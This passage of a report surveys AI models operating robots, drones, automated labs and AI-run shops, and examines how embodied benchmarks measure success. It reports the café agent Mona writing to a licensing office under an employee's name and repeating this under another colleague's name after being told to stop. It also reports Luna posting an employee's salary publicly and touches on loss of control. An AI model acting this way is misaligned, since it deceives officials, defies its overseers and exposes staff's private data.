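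A language model can also help a person program a robot, which is a different ability from operating one. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured this help in August 2025. Anthropic randomly split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had one day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with its own control program, and finally with no person steering.

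The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and reading its sensors. The team without Claude believed an incorrect claim online and rejected the easiest way to connect, until the organisers gave them a hint. Without that hint, the difference between the teams would probably have been larger.

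The team without Claude was faster at writing a control program and at plotting the robot's position, although its program showed the operator only occasional still pictures instead of live video. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

The team with Claude also nearly caused an accident. Its members told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. The humans made the arithmetic error, and the robot's walking controller carried out the command without checking for obstacles.

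The experiment had only two teams, so it can't separate the effect of Claude from differences between the people. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so those who had to do without it may have been slower than people who had never relied on it.

At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone. Like the team without Claude, it got stuck on connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reports on three trials with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human programmers. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

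| | Time for the four tasks that both human teams completed | Lines of code in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was therefore about 19 times faster than the team with Claude. The result shows that connecting a model to an off-the-shelf robot no longer takes much expertise, though someone still has to supply the robot and the laptop. Both human teams were beginners, so the result can't be used to compare the model with robotics engineers.

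Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked it toward the start, but with too little control to bring it back. A person steering the robot by hand can nudge the ball, see it roll off course and adjust the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the robot was physically capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current models could also write such a program with more time and a better harness, but they have not shown this.

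### Finding and following a person with a drone

After Project Fetch, Anthropic and Andon Labs turned to a drone that had to find a certain person in an office and follow them. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* presents flights with a real drone and a simulated benchmark, Drone-Bench, which splits the job into five parts:

- Reconstruct: turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a flat map of obstacles.
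- Localize: work out where the drone is on that map from its current camera picture.
- Navigate: plan a path to another room and fly it, correcting for imprecise controls.
- Detect: find the person in the video from a photo of their face.
- Follow: keep the person in the middle of the picture and at a steady distance.

The language model writes a program for each part, and the program flies the drone. Drone-Bench's developers explain in *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding* that they also considered letting models send commands such as "go forward 3m", but the drone moved far too slowly to follow anyone, and the models were "really bad at this".

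*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* is more favourable to step-by-step control. It finds that even small open models navigate well when they command a drone directly, but fail to follow the required protocol or end the task properly. This is compatible with the less favourable findings, because good navigation does not have to be fast.

Andon Labs tested 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its staff and coding agents together wrote a reference program for each part, so there was no purely human baseline. A model completed a part if its own program did at least as well as the reference. Fable 5 was the best model, passing the reference on every part except Reconstruct, where the best score was about 47% of the reference.

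Those were the best of ten simulated runs. On average, Fable 5 reached the reference on only three of the five parts. The difference matters because one good run in ten is a low bar. If a program reaches the reference with probability *p* in each run, the chance that it does so at least once in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10

which is already 89% for p = 0.2. Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that what models do consistently is about six months behind what they do at their best.

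On the real drone, Fable 5's programs followed a person more closely than the reference program did, but they could not get the drone from room to room. The drone flew into a wall that the software had misidentified as a doorway. An inaccurate map makes the drone's estimated position wrong, so the planned path leads to the wrong place.

Small errors are enough to cause this. In one simulated run, Fable 5 used the lines between the floor tiles to estimate the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the floor, an error of up to four degrees could make the program place a spot 5 metres ahead anywhere from 4.0 to 6.7 metres away.

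The conditions were also easy. The drone flew slowly in a single office with few people, and Andon Labs didn't test it outdoors or in crowds.

Even a cheap drone can follow a person. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* summarises a news report in which programs built with publicly available models flew a consumer drone through a house after someone, mostly without a human pilot. Once such a program is finished, it can run without the language model, so the drone still works if a company later cuts off the user's access to the model. But the program doesn't give the drone the model's ability to plan something new.

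Anthropic and Andon Labs expect that once models reliably match the reference, people will feel pressure to treat human oversight as a burden instead of a safeguard. They point out that programmers used to approve almost every action a coding agent took and stopped within months. Such a shift would be a step toward passive loss of control. The comparison with coding has limits, though, because a programmer can undo most bad edits, but nobody can undo the harm when a drone hits someone.

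### A humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from Stanford and Caltech, examined whether a humanoid still needs a VLA between the language model and the software that moves the body. System 1 fills that role in Figure's Helix. HomeBody replaces the VLA with a library of ready-made skills, which GPT-6 Astra used to operate a physical Unitree G1.

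According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, the library has five skills, including one for grasping and one for opening a drawer. GPT-6 Astra decides what to do and where, and a gaming laptop calculates how the arm moves. According to Leiphone's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」*, the grasping skill keeps correcting the hand's position from camera images, a method called visual servoing. If a grasp misses, the robot tries another grip or moves to a better position. If that fails too, the skill reports the problem and GPT-6 Astra makes a new plan. SayCan had no proper way to detect such failures.

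The robot first explores the kitchen while GPT-6 Astra decides where it should look. The system uses cameras and a laser scanner to measure the room and build a simulated copy of it. This copy and stored pictures serve as a memory of objects out of view.

The researchers gave the robot two tasks. In one, it collected coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the other, a person asked for forgotten medicine without saying where it was. GPT-6 Astra found the right drawer in the stored pictures, and the robot opened it, handed over the medicine and threw away a carton.

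By the time of Berliner Zeitung's report, the team had shown HomeBody performing only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, which is too little to establish how often it succeeds. By comparison, Figure's test of Helix 2.5 covered 420 trials. HomeBody needed no new training for either task, but it can only combine the skills in its library.

It was also slow. The robot stood still while GPT-6 Astra worked out the next step, and the researchers sped up parts of the video, including failed grasps at the drawer, by up to 14 times.

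### What newer models can and cannot yet do

The evidence of improvement is clearest for connecting to a robot and programming it, because Anthropic tested an older and a newer model on the same job. Detecting and following a person has also improved, at least indoors and at low speed.

Navigation has probably improved, but the evidence is less direct. In Artificial Analysis' November test with a simulated G1, the models practised each task five times and kept their notes and code for ten new scenes. A separate controller kept the robot balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving any packages. A year earlier, the models in Butter-Bench had tried to go through walls, but they controlled a real robot and had no practice runs. Researchers would need to repeat Butter-Bench or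 the office loop with current models to find out how much navigation has improved.

Language models still handle objects poorly when they operate a humanoid without a policy trained for the job. In 90 attempts, the nine models in the November test put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine. They could move a box onto a shelf, but only by pressing it between the robot's palms. Newer models do better. On a 100-point scale that gives partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0.

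Even Fable 5 still did worst on the part of Drone-Bench that involves building an accurate map from video, which is a problem mainly for machines that don't come with mapping software. It is also unclear whether newer models are better at waiting for people or noticing that someone has moved. HomeBody's robot handed medicine to a person, but that person had asked for it and was there to take it.

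## Laboratory equipment and hired people

A language model that can't load a dishwasher using a humanoid robot may still be able to get physical work done. Software already controls some equipment, and people can follow instructions sent by chat or email. In both cases the equipment or the person handles the movements, so the model's poor judgment of distances matters much less.

### A laboratory that takes orders as files

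An automated laboratory is a set of machines that each do one job, such as dispensing liquid, keeping samples warm or measuring light. Scheduling software directs the movement of samples from one machine to the next. A model that can write orders in the format this software accepts can run experiments without seeing or gripping anything. The model proposes a batch of experiments, the machines run them and return the measurements, and it uses those to design the next batch.

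An early example is Coscientist, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built around GPT-4 and published in 2023. It searched the web and the equipment's documentation, wrote code for a liquid-handling robot and carried out two well-known types of chemical reaction. People still moved the sample plates by hand.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues at OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks ran the loop on a much larger scale. Ginkgo is a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston. GPT-5's goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein with an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. The test protein glows, so a machine can measure the yield from each sample's brightness. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the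 team chose a biological problem because the bottleneck in much of life science is the number of times researchers can run an experiment, learn from it and try again.

Each plate had 384 tiny wells. GPT-5 chose 78 mixtures per plate, and the laboratory made four copies of each. Software checked every design for mistakes, such as an ingredient that was not in stock or a volume the equipment could not dispense. The machines then filled the wells, left them, usually for 20 hours, and measured the result. The minutes a language model takes to answer add little to a wait that long.

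The laboratory ran 480 of these plates in six months. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures, although their figures for the individual steps add up to 28,008. The best mixture produced protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published method, which cost $698 per gram.

### How much of the gain came from GPT-5

GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts, interpreted the measurements and kept a laboratory notebook. In its first entries, it reported that identical samples gave very different yields. Ginkgo's staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell from over 40% on some plates to a median of 17%. GPT-5 also suggested new ingredients, and staff bought the ones they could find.

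People wrote all the programs that ran the equipment. They also prepared the chemicals and loaded and unloaded the machines. Between steps, they changed the conditions of the experiment:

| Step | Plates | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 146 | First designs, with no earlier results to learn from |
| 1 | 32 | Results from step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Some of the ingredients GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | Better bacterial extract, different DNA, internet access, a computer, more detailed data and the paper with the $698 method |
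| 4 | 62 | Little |
| 5 | 128 | Selection of designs by a scoring guide that experts had written |

Cost and yield both improved sharply in step 3, but too many things changed at once to tell how much each contributed. Before GPT-5 received the paper, it had proposed several of the paper's important ingredients in its notebook, so it was not simply copying.

The 40% saving also owes a lot to decisions that people made. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields:

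Earlier method: 1,676 / 2.4 ≈ 698

Best new mixture: 1,283 / 3.04 ≈ 422

The new mixture was therefore about $390 cheaper per litre and yielded 27% more protein. Only about $65 of that saving came from the ingredients GPT-5 chose. The other $330 or so came from using less bacterial extract and less DNA, by far the most expensive components. The laboratory's standard procedure set the amounts of both, which are the same in all six of the best mixtures. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that made more protein from less extract, though the extract had also improved by then.

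Two other details make the comparison less exact. The $698 comes from another team's published figures, not from a rerun in Ginkgo's laboratory, and the $422 comes from follow-up tests that people did by hand in small tubes. In the plates that the machines filled, the same mixture yielded about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because it got less oxygen. The earlier method has the same problem in such plates.

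Smith and colleagues did not compare GPT-5 with an ordinary optimisation program, although earlier researchers had used machine learning on the same kind of mixture. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a language model can keep a real laboratory doing useful work for months than that it does this better than other software. The improvement also did not carry over fully to other proteins. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard test clearly showed six and a more sensitive test detected nine.

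The checking software worked well, and only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 overrode a required volume to make room for more ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars. Both errors wasted materials but harmed nobody, partly because GPT-5 could only fill in a form with a fixed list of ingredients.

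Other developers also let models write the equipment's programs. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) survey coding agents that write, test and repair programs for laboratories, robots and industrial controllers. They argue that such programs are becoming easy to write, while trustworthy evidence of what they do remains hard to get. Ginkgo's laboratory avoided much of this difficulty because a brightness reading is a quick and fairly objective test. It would be harder for a model to judge from pictures whether an experiment had worked.

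### Novices who ask a model for help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can help people who, unlike Ginkgo's staff, don't already know how to prepare samples. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models.

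The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and three of these formed the core sequence. Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), and so did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is

(4 / 77) / (5 / 76) ≈ 0.79

with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they actually got, they estimate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

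The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made people 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. A decrease is less likely, because the group with models did better on most intermediate measures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without reached the step, and the group with models finished growing cells about six days sooner.

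The models helped least with a task that required choosing the right DNA fragments, where they often gave wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people usually learn by watching.

The trial can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks, and GPT-6 Astra didn't exist yet. A newer model might make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, or detect from camera footage that someone is holding a tool wrongly. The upper limit of 2.62 doesn't apply to newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, the laboratory supplied all the equipment and materials, which a novice working elsewhere would have to find.

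The trial is also only indirect evidence about people carrying out a model's instructions, because the participants were in charge. They decided what to ask, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture. An agent directing a worker could ask for a picture after every step. It could also look for a trained technician instead of a novice.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, which ran the butter-delivery test, has put agents in charge of ordinary businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that ran seven vending machines in company offices, choosing the stock, prices and suppliers. An agent could pay Andon Labs to restock a machine, in effect hiring a person.

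In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. The manager is Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It turned down some computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Luna needed only an ordinary jobs site and a video-calling program for this, not a special service for agents.

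Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson has said that Luna has "full autonomy" apart from the lease, which the company had to sign. But Moneywise adds that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases, and they do a good deal more than that:

| | What Luna did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premises | Arranged waste collection and a security system | Signed a three-year lease and helped with permits |
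| Money | Chose the stock and the prices | Supplied $100,000 and a payment card, and approved large purchases |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and selected | Became the legal employer and guaranteed the pay |
| Supervision | Set schedules, approved time off and wrote an attendance policy | Reviewed its messages and received automatic alerts when it broke its rules |
| Work in the shop | None | Opened up, stocked the shelves and served customers |

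Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and refers the difficult ones to a "Board". A log showing who made each decision would be better evidence, and someone on the discussion site Hacker News had asked for one.

### How well agents manage people

Andon Labs fired an employee on Luna's recommendation, which news outlets reported in August 2026 as Luna firing someone. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, notes that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after more guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon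 Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation, made the final decision and carried it out.

Luna rarely refused its staff anything when left to itself. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on New York Times reporting, says that Luna approved every time-off request, even when this left nobody to open the shop. Luna also posted an employee's salary in a public channel. After four months the shop was down $62,000. Employee Kaia Rivera told the Times that she has to "boss the boss more than in a normal situation" because Luna forgets things.

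A newer model did not fix this. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded no issue. Andon Labs' founders see such cases as a sign that agents often fail to act unless someone prompts them. That fits the evidence, but evidence from one shop isn't enough to tell whether the cause is the model, its memory system or its instructions.

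Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona initially ran on Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. It was worse at judging what its staff could physically do. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. This warning gave Mona the kind of feedback that camera images and error messages provide when an agent controls a robot arm.

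Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that after Mona was told to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. Identity checks can make such impersonation harder. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* explains that signing a contract or applying to the authorities in Sweden usually requires BankID, a digital identity that only a person can get.

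In both businesses, applicants knew that a real company would employ and pay them. Even so, one of the people Luna hired at first worried about an AI scam. Andon Labs' experiments therefore show that agents can recruit and direct people when a company lets them use its legal identity, bank account and reputation. They don't show whether an agent could do so without a company's support. This matters for loss of control because people who do a model's physical work can refuse to continue.

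## How embodied tests measure success

Most robot tests measure success as a percentage, but there is no agreed pass mark for running a shop. Robot success rates vary widely even for a single model. With robot arms, Claude Opus 5.5's have ranged from 25% to 96%.

Test designers choose the tasks, the wording of the instructions, the starting positions of the objects, and whether to use a simulator or real hardware. They also limit the time or number of actions, and decide what counts as success and who checks it. Each of these choices can change a system's score even when the system stays the same.

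### Small changes to a test

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, describe the simulated benchmark on which Apple's AMP1 harness did so well. A program checks where the robot has put the objects. The researchers also varied the conditions and measured the effect. The table shows some of their results for the VLA π0.5, with one from Apple's tests on real arms:

| Choice | System and tasks | Success rates |
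| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal or vague instructions | π0.5, all 120 tasks | 28.0% or 15.3% |
| Objects moved by up to 20 cm or up to 30 cm | π0.5, two easy tasks | 95% or 62.5% |
| Outside camera moved or wrist camera moved | π0.5, two easy tasks | 85% or 60% |
| Model may clear an emergency stop, or the stop ends the trial | AMP1, 12 real tasks | 96% or 87% |

Changing the lighting hardly affected π0.5, which still succeeded in 90 to 100% of attempts. It would therefore look robust in a test that varied only the lighting but fragile in one that moved the wrist camera.

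The mix of tasks can also create a misleading pattern. π0.5 succeeded in about 20% of attempts at seven-step tasks but never succeeded at slightly shorter or longer ones. Yang and colleagues traced this to a single task, putting cubes and blocks in a bin, which makes up most of the seven-step group and repeats the same simple movement.

Time limits matter most for systems that can recover from mistakes. RoboLab-120 allows 20 to 300 seconds per attempt, and in Apple's tests the clock stopped while the model was thinking. Bagherieh and colleagues attribute 71 of the failures with Opus 5.5 to AMP1 itself. In 28 of those, AMP1 ran out of time, usually because it had to try again after dropping something or getting stuck. A longer limit would probably have turned some of these failures into successes.

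### Full success and partial credit

A success rate treats a robot that drops the last of seven blocks the same as one that never moves. Many benchmarks therefore also report a score with partial credit. RoboLab divides a task into subtasks, usually one per object, and each subtask into four events: grasping the object, holding it over the target, letting go, and having it end up in the right place. With the default equal weights, the score is

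score = (1/n) × Σ (events completed in subtask i / 4)

where n is the number of subtasks. If a robot puts an apple in a bowl and then grasps an orange but loses it on the way, it scores (4/4 + 1/4) / 2 ≈ 0.63. It has still failed the task.

On the most complex tasks, π0.5 had a success rate of 13.5% and an average partial-credit score of 0.44. On the simple ones it succeeded more often, 29.7% of the time, but scored lower, at 0.39. A long task offers more chances to earn credit before something goes wrong, so partial-credit scores for tasks of different lengths aren't comparable. The choice of measure can also change a ranking. On NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, a policy called HiDream-O1-Embodied completed more tasks than Cosmos3-Nano-Policy (39.9% against 36.8%) but earned slightly less partial credit (50.5 against 51.9 out of 100).

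Partial credit is most useful for noticing progress early. Suppose a task has four stages, the robot completes each with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. Then

success rate = p⁴ and average score = (p + p² + p³ + p⁴) / 4

| p | Success rate | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 6% | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 41% | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 0.88 |

A system with *p* = 0.5 may seem useless to someone who looks only at its success rate, and they may then be surprised when a moderate improvement makes it work most of the time. GPT-6 Astra may be in this position on RoboDojo's precision tasks, where Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 4.0% but a score of 12.65 out of 100. For someone who wants to use the robot, though, full success is usually the better measure, because a robot that carries a glass to the shelf and then drops it still earns some credit even though the glass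 is broken.

### Nine successes in ten

If a robot succeeds in nine of ten attempts, its true success rate might be 90%, or it might be much lower if the robot was lucky. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. NVIDIA recommends the Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates this range directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in a fixed number of independent attempts.

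The lower limit L is the true rate at which a result at least this good would happen only 2.5% of the time. For nine successes in ten, that means

10 L⁹ (1 − L) + L¹⁰ = 0.025, so L ≈ 0.555

The first term is the chance of exactly nine successes and the second is the chance of ten. The upper limit U is the true rate at which a result this bad or worse would happen only 2.5% of the time. Nine or fewer successes means anything except ten, so

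1 − U¹⁰ = 0.025, so U ≈ 0.997

If researchers ran many tests and calculated a 95% interval this way each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The same method gives:

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55.5 to 99.7% |
| 63 of 70 | 90% | 80.5 to 95.9% |
| 927 of 1,030 | 90% | 88.0 to 91.8% |
| 9 of 9 | 100% | 66 to 100% |
| 104 of 108 (AMP1, real arms) | 96% | 91 to 99% |
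| 94 of 108 (AMP1 without the recovery function) | 87% | 79 to 93% |

A robot that succeeds in nine of ten attempts could still have a true failure rate of almost half. Even after 70 attempts, the range of plausible success rates is 15 percentage points wide. RoboLab normally runs ten attempts per task, which is enough for an overall average but not for claims about a single task. Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 attempts for claims of that kind. The leaderboard takes some account of this uncertainty by listing FLUX 3 Action and a system called Cosmic as tied, because 515 and 508 successes in 1,200 attempts are too close to show which is better.

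### Trials on twelve tasks

The interval of 91 to 99% estimates how often AMP1 would succeed if Bagherieh and colleagues repeated their twelve tasks under the same conditions. Nine more attempts at packing cans would narrow the interval but give no evidence about whether AMP1 can plug in a cable.

For other tasks, the number that matters is closer to 12 than to 108. Suppose the researchers had drawn their twelve tasks at random from everything people might want the arm to do. AMP1 did well on all twelve, with at least seven successes in nine on each. The share of all tasks on which it does well could still be as low as

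0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

so it might do badly on a quarter of them. And the tasks were not a random draw, because the researchers designed them. A different set can give a very different result. On RoboDojo's two-armed tasks, AMP1 with the same model succeeded in 26.4% of attempts before it had practised.

The simulated results have a milder form of this problem. All ten attempts at a RoboLab task start from the same scene, so they mostly measure how consistently a system handles one arrangement of objects. With Gemini 4 Argon, AMP1 succeeded in all ten attempts at 76 of the tasks and in 267 of 440 attempts at the other 44. The published interval for its 85.6% average is 83.5 to 87.5%, which is what 1,200 independent attempts would give. If each task counts as one observation instead, the success rates of the tasks have a standard deviation of at least 0.19, and the margin of error is at least

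1.96 × 0.19 / √120 ≈ 0.034

The interval is then at least as wide as 82 to 89%. This interval is better for predicting how AMP1 would do on new tasks of the same kind.

### Memorised layouts

A trained policy can score highly by memorising where things are. If the plate is always at the back left in both the demonstrations and the test, a policy can learn to reach there without learning to find the plate. Yang and colleagues criticise LIBERO, the benchmark that supplied the kitchen tasks in the Embody tests, for using nearly identical scenes for training and testing.

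LIBERO-PRO is a modified version of LIBERO that checks for memorisation by swapping the positions of objects or changing the instruction to name a different object. In the version that Bagherieh and colleagues used, with 30 tasks changed in both ways, π0.5 succeeded in only 34.9% of attempts, even though its developers had fine-tuned it on LIBERO demonstrations. MolmoAct, another VLA, succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on the original LIBERO, according to its developers. The policies are different, so the gap between these figures isn't an exact measure of memorisation, but a policy that had learned to find the objects should have little trouble when two of them change places.

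AMP1, which had no LIBERO training, succeeded in 95.2% of the changed tasks. Only HarnessPAI scored higher, at 96.5%. It had improved its program on layouts that were also in the test, and it directs a VLA trained on LIBERO demonstrations.

According to Bagherieh and colleagues, these demonstrations also reveal unwritten rules. LIBERO's instructions don't specify which side of the stove counts as the front or how far a drawer has to open. The demonstrations all satisfy the checking program, so a policy that copies them opens the drawer far enough even though the instructions don't state the rule. AMP1 had to guess the rules, and in almost all its failures on the affected group of tasks, it stopped because it had incorrectly classified the task as complete.

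RoboLab reduces the problem by testing policies trained only on recordings of real robots. But its scenes are public and each task has one standard layout, so a system that practised on them would be practising on the test. RoboDojo has several sets of layouts, so Bagherieh and colleagues could let AMP1 practise on one set and test it on another.

### When the checking program is wrong

AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon failed 173 of its 1,200 RoboLab attempts. Bagherieh and colleagues examined every one of them and blamed the benchmark for 121:

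| Cause | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| Object is hard or impossible to hold with a normal grasp | 77 |
| Checking program rejected a correct result | 44 |
| AMP1 made a mistake | 47 |
| Google's safety filter blocked a request | 5 |

Some of the checking errors are obvious. In one task, the instruction is to put cartons "on the box". The box is closed, but the program checks whether the cartons are inside it. AMP1 put both cartons on top ten times, and the program counted each attempt as a failure. In another task, AMP1 lifted a pitcher more than 8 cm, but the check for a 5 cm lift did not register it.

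It is more debatable whether to correct for the 77 failures with difficult objects. The gripper opens to 85 mm, and the objects include a pomegranate 115 mm wide and a heavy drill that slips out of the fingers. But real homes contain such objects, and a better manipulator would be able to move them. AMP1 itself succeeded in 66 of 160 attempts on the 16 affected tasks, for example by putting a finger through the hole of a bagel. It makes more sense to correct only for the 44 wrong rejections, which raises the success rate from 85.6% to 89.3%.

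Even that correction may be too generous. The system's builders judged its failures themselves, and they report no similar review of its 1,027 successes, although a checking program can wrongly pass a run as well as wrongly fail one. NVIDIA describes a policy that was supposed to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. It also put in an orange, and the run still passed. In Apple's trials on real arms, moving an object that the instruction didn't mention counted as a failure. If about 4% of AMP1's simulated successes were wrong in this way, they would cancel out the 44 wrong rejections.

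The checking errors probably lowered other systems' scores on the leaderboard too, so they matter less for the ranking than for judging how close AMP1 is to perfect. They matter more as scores rise. A few dozen wrong rejections make little difference for a policy that fails 72% of the time, but they are a quarter of AMP1's failures.

### Simulation and hardware

Researchers use simulators mainly because real tests take a long time. AMP1's successful trials on real arms lasted 280 seconds on average. At that rate, 100 attempts at each of 120 tasks would take one arm 39 days, not counting the time to put the objects back. Zhang and colleagues add that installing dozens of competing policies on the same hardware would be impractical, and that unsafe movements can end a real test early, as happened in their own tests.

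But a simulator leaves out some of the difficulty. RoboLab gives AMP1 perfect depth measurements and exact camera positions. On the real arms, small errors in the camera positions contributed to collisions with the table and the bin. RoboLab also has no cloth, cables or bags, and few tasks that depend on controlling force. ASPIRE's programs for the cube pyramid never failed in simulation but rarely worked on the real arm.

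Yang and colleagues tested whether RoboLab at least puts policies in the right order. They compared it with RoboArena, which tests policies on real robots and gives each an Elo rating, the system that chess uses. A policy gains points when it beats another and loses them when it is beaten. In the usual version, a lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a policy that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of comparisons. The rating doesn't show how often either policy completes a task, since one bad policy can reliably beat another.

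The two benchmarks ranked the policies in the same order, but only four policies had results on both. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly about 4% of the time. None of the four was a language-model agent, so the comparison gives little reason to trust the simulator's ranking of AMP1. NVIDIA claims on its leaderboard page that policies rank in RoboLab "as they do in the real world", but four policies are too few to establish that.

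Apple's results provide a little more support. π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of attempts on RoboLab-120 and 27.8% on the twelve real tasks. FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 42.9% and 45.4%, respectively. The tasks were different, so the close match is partly luck, but AMP1, FLUX 3 Action and π0.5 ranked in the same order on both.

### What five benchmarks test

| Benchmark | Setting | What it tests | Best results |
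| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboLab-120 | Simulated arm | Picking and placing in scenes that policies have not trained on | AMP1 86.0%, next best 57.1% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Simulated arm | Familiar tasks with changed positions or instructions | HarnessPAI 96.5% with practice, AMP1 95.2% without |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Simulated home | 1,000 everyday activities | On two activities only: ASPIRE 100% with practice, AMP1 96% without |
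| RoboArena | Real arms | Which of two policies does better | π0.5 first of the four policies compared with RoboLab |
| EmbodiedBench | Simulation | High-level planning and low-level control by language models | GPT-4o 28.9% on low-level manipulation (2025) |

The RoboLab figure comes from the leaderboard in mid-November 2026. It is based on 3,000 attempts, which is why it differs slightly from the 85.6% in Apple's paper. NVIDIA has paused new submissions while it revises the process.

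Bagherieh and colleagues tested AMP1 on two of BEHAVIOR-1K's thousand activities, 25 times each, using a wheeled robot with two arms. AMP1 succeeded in 48 of the 50 attempts (96%), while programs written by people succeeded in 54%. This is good evidence that AMP1 can operate a mobile robot, but two activities are too few to measure how well it does household work in general.

The EmbodiedBench result is too old to show what current models can do. It comes from GPT-4o, which was released in 2024, and models have become much better at controlling robot arms since then. Measuring what they can do now would require running the benchmark again with a current model and a harness that lets it write code.

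### Why a low score is weak evidence of inability

On the same 30 RoboLab tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 25.3% with the Astranomy harness and 84.7% with AMP1. Each score measures the combination of model and harness, not the model alone.

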